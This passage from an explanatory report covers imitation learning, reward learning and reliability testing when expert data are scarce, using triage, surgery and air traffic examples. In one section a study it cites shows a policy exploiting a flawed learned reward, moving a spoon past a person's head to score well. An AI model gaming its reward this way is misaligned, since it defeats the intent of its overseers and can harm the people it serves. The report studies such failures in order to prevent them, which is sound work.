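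When the researchers added the description, the accuracy of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023, rose from 49% to 80% for high targets and from 51% to 76% for low targets. Voting raised these figures to 83% and 86%. The method did not work with Falcon-7B, a language model unrelated to the air traffic program, which chose correctly less than half the time even with voting.

Ravichandran and colleagues later ran the scenarios on newer models, without voting. Four general models averaged between 66% and 75% accuracy with a target, compared with about 50% without one. A model trained specifically on human values reached 83%. These averages rest on very few cases. Only three scenarios covered following protocol, each tested with a high and a low target, so one different answer changes the score for that attribute by 17 percentage points.

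#### Scoring the options before choosing

A language model asked to follow several attributes at once may fall back on its own preferences. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, therefore used the model to score the options and left the choice to a simple formula. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, works as follows:

1. For each attribute, the program gives the language model a definition and the five most similar scenarios from a labelled collection.
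2. The model writes its reasons and scores all the options together, from 0 to 1.
3. The program measures the distance between each option's scores and the person's profile, and picks the closest option.

Suppose a medic's profile is 0.8 for continuing care and 0.3 for avoiding risk. The model scores staying with the current patient at 0.9 and 0.4, and moving to a new one at 0.1 and 0.5. The distance from the profile is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14, for staying and √(0.7² + 0.2²), or 0.73, for moving, so the program selects staying. If another medic takes over, the program can reuse the same scores with that medic's profile.

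The study tested the method on general moral questions and on preferences about chatbot answers, where it beat written instructions by a modest margin. The table gives the percentage of choices that best matched the target profile.

| Test | Model | Written instructions | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Moral questions | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8 | 58.9 |
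| Chatbot answers | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0 | 59.0 |
| Chatbot answers | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2 | 68.4 |

In a separate comparison with smaller models, removing the labelled examples lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.9 points. A service that cannot afford expert labels might therefore lose little without them. Labelled examples could help more in triage, since a language model has probably seen less text about battlefield medicine than about everyday morality.

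Kitware, which employs the researchers behind these studies, also applied this approach to triage, using examples from that field. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* states that the resulting systems earned higher trust ratings than baseline models, but gives no figures for triage.

#### Would medics delegate to it?

The most direct evidence comes from *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of conference slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues. It reports a test with 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The researchers measured four attributes in each participant, including how far they put their own safety first and how far they favour casualties from their own unit. They then showed participants decisions by three systems. One matched the participant's profile, one was far from it, and the third was a baseline with no target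 profile. Participants rated their trust in each system and chose which they would rather delegate to.

Participants preferred the matched system to the baseline in 85% of forced choices, which is the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first. The link with trust was much weaker. The correlation between how closely a system's decisions matched the participant's and how much the participant trusted it was 0.23, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

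The medics also had to choose between two systems and could not refuse both, so the 85% doesn't show whether they would hand over decisions to either. People may also prefer a system that shares their faults. A medic who puts too much weight on personal safety could well favour a system that does the same, regardless of how the casualties fare. Two of the researchers worked for Kitware, so the test was not fully independent of the developers, although another company, CACI, led the evaluation.

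Other tests provide less evidence about experts. Shortland, Cohn and colleagues ran a pilot study of trust in triage systems with 263 civilians, choosing people without medical training. In October 2025, British defence researchers working with DARPA held trials with simulated mass casualties at two military bases, according to UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*.

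All of this work used simulated or written cases, so nobody has shown how the systems would perform with real casualties. DARPA (2023) described a second phase of the programme devoted to mass-casualty triage, but according to Kitware, that phase also included cybersecurity when it began in April 2025.

### Surgery: imitation in steps

Surgical robots suit imitation learning because surgeons control many of them from a console, which can record the camera images and every movement of the instruments. The best-known case is SRT-H, which Kim and colleagues described in *Science Robotics* in 2025 and applied to gallbladder removal. SRT-H is a surgical robot system built on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

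SRT-H is a hierarchical system with two policies. One uses the camera images to generate the next step in words, and the other turns those words and the images into movements. This shortens the horizon for the policy that moves the instruments. Surgeons can also correct the robot with a short phrase such as "move the left arm higher", which takes less time than a new demonstration. But a wrong choice of step can still put the robot in a situation not covered by the surgeons' demonstrations.

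Recording more operations is expensive, so later projects have looked for other data. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses openly available videos of surgery. These videos contain far more anatomical variety than one laboratory can record, but they show only how the instruments moved, not the commands that moved them. A learner has to infer those commands or combine the videos with robot recordings.

Giving the robot a smaller job also limits the risk. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates several general-purpose imitation policies on suture following, in which an assistant keeps the thread under control while the surgeon sews, and concludes that this kind of help is a feasible and clinically meaningful target for imitation learning. The surgeon is still operating and can notice a mistake at once, although the robot has to respond to the surgeon's movements as well as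 to the tissue.

The number of different organs or patients matters more than the number of recorded movements when judging a surgical result. A robot that has made 1,000 cuts on five gallbladders has worked on only five anatomies. Bleeding, scarring and inflammation can also change the task, and dead tissue in a laboratory does not bleed the way a patient does.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the three cases for which the developers' results can be set side by side with the experts' contribution.

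| | Flying | Air traffic control | Battlefield triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts supplied | Recorded manoeuvres, including one demonstration for the transfer | Interviews, workshops, grades and written comments | Interviews and answers to test scenarios |
| Source of the system's skill | Imitation, then practice in simulation | Hand-written rules or route search | A pretrained language model |
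| Measure of success | Closeness to the pilot's rotation rates | An assessor's verdict | Medics' preference over a baseline |
| Main result | Both manoeuvres completed in a heavier aircraft | Satisfactory in three of four areas | Preferred in 85% of forced choices |
| Setting | Simulator | Simulator | Test scenarios |

Only the pilots taught mainly by demonstration. A split-S maneuver has a definite shape, so one good recording contains most of what a policy needs to reproduce, and software can measure how far the policy departs from the recording. Controlling a sector full of aircraft has no comparable shape to copy. Experts in air traffic control and triage instead described what matters, then judged the results or supplied their own preferences. In all three fields, each expert may provide very little data, but the data serves different purposes.

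The measures of success also aren't interchangeable. Low error in copying a manoeuvre doesn't show whether a pilot would approve of flying it in that situation, and a medic's preference can't replace an assessor's verdict. If Project Bluebird had asked controllers only whether Hawk's style resembled their own, it might have missed the six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation.

Single cases usually lack a comparison that would show what caused the result. Hawk improved after its developers read the examiners' reports, but they might have found some of the same faults without them. A second team working for the same seven months without the reports would have served as a control. The triage test used the baseline system as a control, so its result is easier to interpret, though the question it tested was narrower.

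Published cases are also a selected sample. Suppose 20 teams each try a method that adds nothing, and each has a 10% chance of getting an impressive result by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If only successful teams publish, readers won't learn of the failed attempts. Selection can also happen within a project, when developers choose which manoeuvres, scenarios or versions to report.

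Project Bluebird is a partial exception because it published failing grades for both of its programs. Publishing them may have been easier because the paper's main contribution was the examination, which the failures helped to justify. A team whose main contribution is the program has less reason to publish a failed test, although reading about the failure could save another air traffic service months of its controllers' time.

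## Tests of reliability when few expert cases are available

A policy trained on few expert cases can pass every test its developers run and still fail in use. Many rules fit the same few cases, and some depend on details that had nothing to do with the expert's choice. Suppose the air traffic service's record contains three examples of some conflict, and the controllers turned an aircraft left in some and right in others. An irrelevant yes-or-no detail, such as whether the flight number is even, has a one in eight chance of matching all three choices. If the record contains 30 such details, about four will match. With ten examples, the chance that any of the 30 details matches every choice is about 3%.

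More data removes accidental correlations, but not a detail that always accompanies the expert's action. For example, the controllers' software might highlight an aircraft when they select it, just before they give it an instruction. A policy that receives the highlight as input may learn to instruct whichever aircraft is highlighted, and it will predict the recorded instructions almost perfectly. In use, nobody has selected an aircraft yet, so the policy lacks the highlight it relied on to choose one.

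### Cues left by the expert's own actions

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the same problem with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking better than a pedestrian does.

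Researchers trained two policies on each of five simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and the video game Pong. The two policies had identical networks and learned from the same demonstrations, but one could also see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both predicted the expert's actions in held-back demonstrations almost perfectly. But the policy with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it scored lower in play despite having a lower error on the held-back demonstrations.

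The researchers had planted that cue themselves, so they also cited an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues in which the cue arose naturally. Of the two policies in that study, only one was given the car's recent positions.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-back demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
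| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have chosen the policy that drove worse. The policy with less information did better on all three driving measures, although the counts of interventions and collisions varied a lot between runs.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to find out which inputs the expert really used:

1. They trained one network to imitate the expert while hiding a random subset of the inputs each time, and told the network which ones were hidden. The network then contained a policy for every possible subset.
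2. They ran a mixture of these policies and picked out the situations in which the policies disagreed most.
3. They asked the expert what to do in those situations, and kept the subset whose policy best matched the answers.

Asking the expert a few questions improved the confused policy on the hopping robot and a simple driving task. DAgger needed tens of thousands of questions to reach similar scores on the robot, and hundreds on the driving task. Asking the expert did not help on the video games, but a second version, which tried out the policies and compared their scores, did. That version requires a reliable automatic score. Both versions also work best when each input describes a separate feature of the situation, which is rarely true of raw images.

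In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) chose which inputs to hide without asking the expert any questions. Their method varies the task's starting state and uses the results to make that choice. They proved that, under certain assumptions, it never hides an input the expert relied on, but they demonstrated it only on two small control tasks.

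Later researchers concentrated on the previous action, because almost any record of recent events reveals it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses the term "copycat problem" for a model's tendency to learn to repeat that action. Controllers leave most aircraft on their present heading most of the time, so an assistant that repeats the last instruction would agree with the record at most moments but never begin a necessary turn. In robotics, according to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations often makes imitation worse, and most of the best policies still use only the current observation. An air traffic assistant can't easily ignore the past, because a controller needs to know what a pilot has already been told.

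Sometimes the record lacks information that the learner needs. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline sales. Ticket prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a learner that doesn't know the date may conclude that higher prices cause higher sales. Statisticians can sometimes separate the effect of price from that of the season by using a variable that changes ticket prices without otherwise affecting sales, such as the price of fuel. For air traffic control, it would usually be simpler to add the missing information to the data, such as pilots' radio calls.

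### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Pretraining on large datasets has not solved this problem. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) adapted π0, a pretrained robot model, to two tasks on a real robot arm, recording each task from a different camera position. When they gave the instruction for one task but used the camera position from the other, the robot often carried out the other task. It succeeded 20% of the time.

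The researchers then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions. Success on the original mismatched pairs rose to 75%, and the robot stopped choosing its task based on the camera position. Generating artificial images from the other position raised success to 55%.

They also worked out how strongly an irrelevant feature predicts a relevant one when a dataset consists of two equally large parts with nothing in common. On a scale from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect match), the strength is

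4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety of both features within the two parts, measured in bits. Suppose one controller recorded only morning sessions and the other only evening sessions, and each always used one technique. C is then 0 and the connection is perfect, so the assistant may learn that the time of day determines the technique. If each controller covered four equally common kinds of traffic and used four equally common techniques, C would be 8 and the strength 0.33. More variety weakens the false connection without removing it. Overlap between the two parts weakens it further, so it would help if each controller recorded a few sessions on the other's shift.

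More variety in the demonstrations can also reduce reliability. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero, because the camera position now identified the task.

*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) notes that models learn a shortcut when it is easier to learn than the real cause, even if the real cause predicts better. *What Matters, When?* (2026) still describes pretrained robot policies as sensitive to irrelevant objects in view.

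Experts could help by showing what they pay attention to. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer a cloned policy towards the same parts of the image. Eye-tracking would take almost none of the controllers' 40 hours if they wore the equipment while recording sessions. However, people can look at something without using it.

### Reward models that learn the wrong reason

A reward model can make the same mistake, and training a policy on it makes the consequences worse because the policy learns to do whatever scores highly. Tien, He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons made by a program with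 access to the true reward. They then trained one policy on the reward model and another on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the reward model | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward model also scored the poor policy trained on it above the good one, so the error was in the reward rather than in the policy's training.

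In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which was positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. Within the recordings, a smaller value almost always meant that the spoon was closer. During training, however, the robot learned to reduce the value further by moving the spoon past the person's head. The new test comparisons came from similar recordings, so they could not expose the mistake.

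Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. With errors in the comparisons, test accuracy stayed high but the policy's performance dropped sharply. One reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-back comparisons produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. In the feeding task, success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model's input left out information about the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this information, so the information was essential only for learning the reward.

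In the scratching task, more data, a larger model and perfect comparisons did not help. Performance improved greatly once the researchers gave the reward model an explicit signal for whether the robot had scratched. The controllers could supply a similar signal by marking when separation was assured, which a reward model might never infer from aircraft positions alone.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues followed up this work in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), in which a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task. When the researchers swapped the colours, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on the task of picking up the cube fell from 98% to 54%, barely better than guessing. The accuracy of a model that worked from images fell from 83% to 17%, so it usually rated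 the wrong cube higher.

Their method adds a short reason to each comparison, in this case that the cube is larger. A language model turns the reason into a direction in the vector space used to represent the recordings. Training makes the preference depend on how the two recordings differ along that direction, and penalises the reward model for responding to any other differences. After training on two tasks, accuracy following the colour swap was 82% with reasons and 60% without. It was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included reasons.

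Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped the methods that did not use reasons in this way, whereas the new method reached 91%. When experts have little time, a reason may therefore be more useful than several extra comparisons. However, all the evidence comes from simulations in which a program supplied the reasons. Real controllers may give incomplete reasons or explain a habit after the fact.

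*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the length and style of an answer as examples of misleading cues in language models. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues that changing the model can only partly solve the problem, and that developers should control what varies between the options they show people. If safe plans also tend to have fewer instructions, the service could ask the controllers to compare plans with the same number of instructions.

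### What a run without failures can prove

Accuracy on recorded cases can be misleading, so developers have to let the policy act and count its failures. Having no failures is stronger evidence of reliability when there are more trials.

Suppose the assistant fails in a share p of sessions. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

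p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 clean sessions the result is 5.8%. An assistant with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 50 without a failure, so the service can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. To find how many clean sessions it would need for a stricter claim, solve the same equation for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Watching time at half an hour each |
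|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 14.5 hours |
| 5% or more | 59 | 29.5 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 149.5 hours |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 1,497.5 hours |

If the two controllers watched separate sessions for all 40 hours, they could cover 80 sessions, enough to support an upper limit of 3.7% on the failure rate if none failed. A single failure raises the number of sessions needed, so showing a rate below 1% takes 473 sessions if one of them fails.

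An assistant whose true failure rate is within the permitted 1% can also fail the test. At a true rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 sessions without a failure. It would need a true rate of 0.1% to pass about three times in four.

The formula assumes that trials are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will operate. If developers ran 30 traffic scenarios ten times each with little variation, the 300 results might carry no more information than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10% instead of 1%. Counting decisions instead of sessions causes the same error on a larger scale. If 50 sessions contain 10,000 decisions, treating the decisions as independent would suggest a failure rate below 0.03% per decision, even though one misunderstanding can affect every decision for the rest of a session.

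Tests that contain only ordinary traffic don't measure performance in emergencies, however many tests are run. Random test sessions can miss a rare situation as easily as random recordings can. Even when they include an emergency that occurs in one session in 100, a 10% failure rate in that emergency adds only 0.1 percentage points to the overall failure rate. If the simulator can reproduce the emergency, the service could test it separately. Twenty-nine runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 10% in that emergency, though the result would still depend on how closely the staged emergencies resemble real ones.

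Choosing between versions weakens the evidence, as publishing only successful projects does. If ten versions of the assistant each fail in 5.8% of sessions, the chance that at least one completes 50 sessions without a failure is 40%. If the developers test all ten and keep one that had no failures, they need to test it again on new sessions before quoting the 6% limit.

### Cases held back for testing

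The service could test the assistant without using the controllers' time by holding back some of the 50 recorded sessions, but the assistant couldn't then train on them. A test session counts as clean if the assistant chooses the same instruction as the controller at every decision.

The table shows both effects. The last column uses the earlier theoretical bound for a list of 1,000 candidate policies that includes the expert's own.

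| Sessions held back | Sessions left for training | Limit on sessions with a departure, if the test is clean | Limit guaranteed by training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 45% | 22% |
| 10 | 40 | 26% | 25% |
| 25 | 25 | 11% | 40% |

Testing on five held-out sessions proves less than the theory already guarantees if its assumptions hold. Holding back 25 gives a stronger test, but the assistant is probably worse because it has fewer sessions to train on. This tradeoff is more severe for rare situations. If the record contains three examples of a conflict, holding back one for testing removes a third of the training examples, and a single test case shows very little.

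Cross-validation partly solves this problem. Developers divide the sessions into, say, five groups and train five times, leaving out a different group each time, so that every session is used for both training and testing. But this tests five slightly different policies, none of which is the one the service would use. It also doesn't show what happens after the assistant makes a mistake, because the recordings follow the controllers' actions, so a copycat policy could easily pass.

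### Comparing two versions with fewer trials

Deciding whether a new version beats an old one is a separate problem. Robotics researchers usually have 10 to 60 trials for such a comparison, according to Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*. In a conventional test, they must fix the number of trials in advance and check the result once. If the result is unclear, they can't simply add trials and test again, because each extra check is another chance for luck to mislead them. If the two versions are equally good, checking five times at the usual 5% level produces a false winner about 14% of the time.

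Sequential tests are designed for checking results repeatedly as trials accumulate. In STEP, a sequential test by Snyder and colleagues, the developers choose the maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of wrongly declaring one version better. A program then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts at each stage. It spreads the permitted risk over the whole test, so that if the two versions are equally good, the total risk stays within the chosen limit whatever their shared success rate. The test stops early if one version is clearly better, but may end without naming a winner if the two are close.

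STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, with the largest savings when the versions being compared were closest. Across several tasks in one comparison, it saved more than 160 simulated trials. If each of two versions of the assistant had to complete up to 40 half-hour sessions, watching every session would take the full 40 hours, and a 32% saving would free about 13 of them. The test shows only which version is better, so both could still be unsafe.

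### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

A simulator can run thousands of trials without an expert, but its results may be systematically too favourable. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running a small number of trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same situation. Their estimate of the real success rate is

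average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the paired trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 44 times in simulation and 41 times in reality, so the simulated success rate is six percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 84%.

The method saves real trials only if the simulator predicts individual results well. In the example, if simulated and real results differed in five of the 50 pairs, the differences between paired results would vary about a third less than the real results themselves, so fewer real trials would give the same precision. If they differed in nine pairs, the differences would vary more than the real results, and the developers would do better to ignore the simulator. Badithela and colleagues measured savings of 20% to 25% in real robot trials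 with two kinds of policy. They also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

The researchers borrowed this approach from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few human labels with many automatic ones. Others have applied it to tasks such as classifying galaxies. The air traffic service could use it too, with a controller's verdict in place of the real trial and an automatic score in place of the simulated one. The sessions with both a verdict and a score would have to be a random sample of all the test sessions.

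This could give a better estimate of how often the controllers approve of the assistant's work, but it can't prove that serious failures are very rare. Even if the controllers and the automatic score agreed in all 50 paired sessions, they might still disagree in up to 5.8% of all sessions, by the same formula as before. A million more automatic scores would not reduce that limit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which applies the method to fine robot work, therefore reserves about 90% of the permitted error for the paired trials.

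### Calling a person when the policy is unsure

If the service can't prove that the assistant is reliable everywhere, it could let the assistant act only where it is confident and call a controller otherwise. This is called deferral. The confidence threshold is hard to set because a policy's stated probabilities are often wrong. Instructions that the assistant gives a 90% chance of being right may be right only 70% of the time.

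Conformal calibration replaces the stated probabilities with a threshold based on the assistant's record. It uses the same ranking idea as the method for choosing training cases described earlier. The acceptable share of errors is α.

1. The controllers give their own instruction for n cases that the assistant has not trained on.
2. For each case, the program calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the assistant had given to the controller's instruction. A high score means that the controller's choice surprised the assistant.
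3. The program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. In use, the program lists every instruction to which the assistant gives a probability of at least 1 − q. If there is exactly one, the assistant acts. Otherwise it calls a controller.

With 99 cases and an α of 5%, q is the 95th lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.70, so an instruction needs a probability of at least 0.30 to be on the list. If the assistant gives "turn left" 85%, only that instruction is on the list, and the assistant acts. If it gives "turn left" 48% and "turn right" 42%, both are on the list and it calls. It also calls if it gives four instructions 25% each, since none reaches the threshold.

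If a new case comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling in the lowest 95, and whenever it does, the controller's instruction is on the list. So the assistant acts alone on an instruction that differs from the controller's in at most 5% of cases on average. This guarantee holds however bad the assistant is, though a bad one calls more often.

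Calibration takes little expert time by the standards of this field. The service could run 99 simulated sessions and ask the controllers about one randomly chosen decision from each, which would take about two and a half hours at 90 seconds per decision. A stricter limit takes longer, since an α of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, or about 25 hours.

### The limits of the guarantee

The 5% limit applies to an average over all cases, including those in which the assistant calls for help. If it acts alone in only half of them, up to 10% of the instructions it gives alone could differ from the controller's. The limit also applies to an average over possible sets of 99 calibration cases. About one set in 20 would give a threshold that allows departures in more than 9% of cases. Even 5% would allow ten departures in a session of 200 decisions. Many of these might be harmless differences in preference,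 because the method measures agreement with a controller, not safety.

Because the limit applies to an average and emergencies are rare, the assistant could act alone and be wrong in every emergency and still meet the limit. The service could calibrate separately for emergencies, but at an α of 5% it would need at least 19 labelled examples of emergencies, and the 50 recorded sessions may contain none.

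The guarantee weakens when conditions change, because new cases no longer come from the same source as the calibration cases. Suppose the service redraws some routes, and the assistant now acts on its own and gets it wrong in half of the decisions on those routes. If those routes account for 20% of traffic, the share of all decisions with such errors rises from 5% to 14%. The method would not detect this increase. Retraining the assistant also changes its scores, as does giving it more control, because it then encounters different situations. After any such change, the controllers would have to label new cases.

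Causal confusion makes the problem worse because a policy that relies on the wrong cue can be confident when it is wrong. The robot that chose its task by camera position had a clear cue, but not the right one. If the air traffic assistant relies on a detail that accompanied the controllers' choices in every calibration case, its confidence may stay high when that detail no longer predicts the right choice, and then it won't call for help. A separate check for unfamiliar situations, such as the distance measure used to select training cases, could catch some of these failures, but only if it measures the feature that has changed.

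### Does deferral save expert time?

Deferral gives the easy cases to the machine and returns the hardest ones to the scarce experts, so the share of expert time saved can be much smaller than the share of decisions the assistant handles. Suppose a half-hour session has 180 easy decisions that take a controller six seconds each and 20 hard ones that take 36 seconds each. An assistant that makes all the easy decisions handles 90% of the total but saves only 60% of the controller's time, or 18 minutes. If the controller has been doing something else and needs 54 seconds to understand the traffic before each hard decision, the assistant saves no time at all.

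The remaining work may also be harder to do well. Controllers who no longer handle routine traffic get less practice, and calls for help will tend to cluster when bad weather makes many situations unfamiliar at once. A controller covering several sectors could receive several urgent calls in the same minute. Raising the threshold for calls would reduce the load, but Gao and colleagues warn that withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

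The objection is weaker for the assistant in the invented example, because it only makes suggestions. The controller is already watching the traffic, so the assistant can show nothing when it is unsure. That avoids the delay in understanding the situation, but the service still needs as many controllers on duty as before. Deferral is therefore easier to justify as a way to prevent errors than as a way to save experts' time.

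Asking an expert about difficult cases can save time later if the assistant learns from the answers in training. It should then need to ask less often, just as the number of requested labels fell in the experiments on selecting cases. But the same answers can't be used to recalibrate the assistant, because they come from a skewed sample. Each retrained version would need another two and a half hours of randomly drawn cases.
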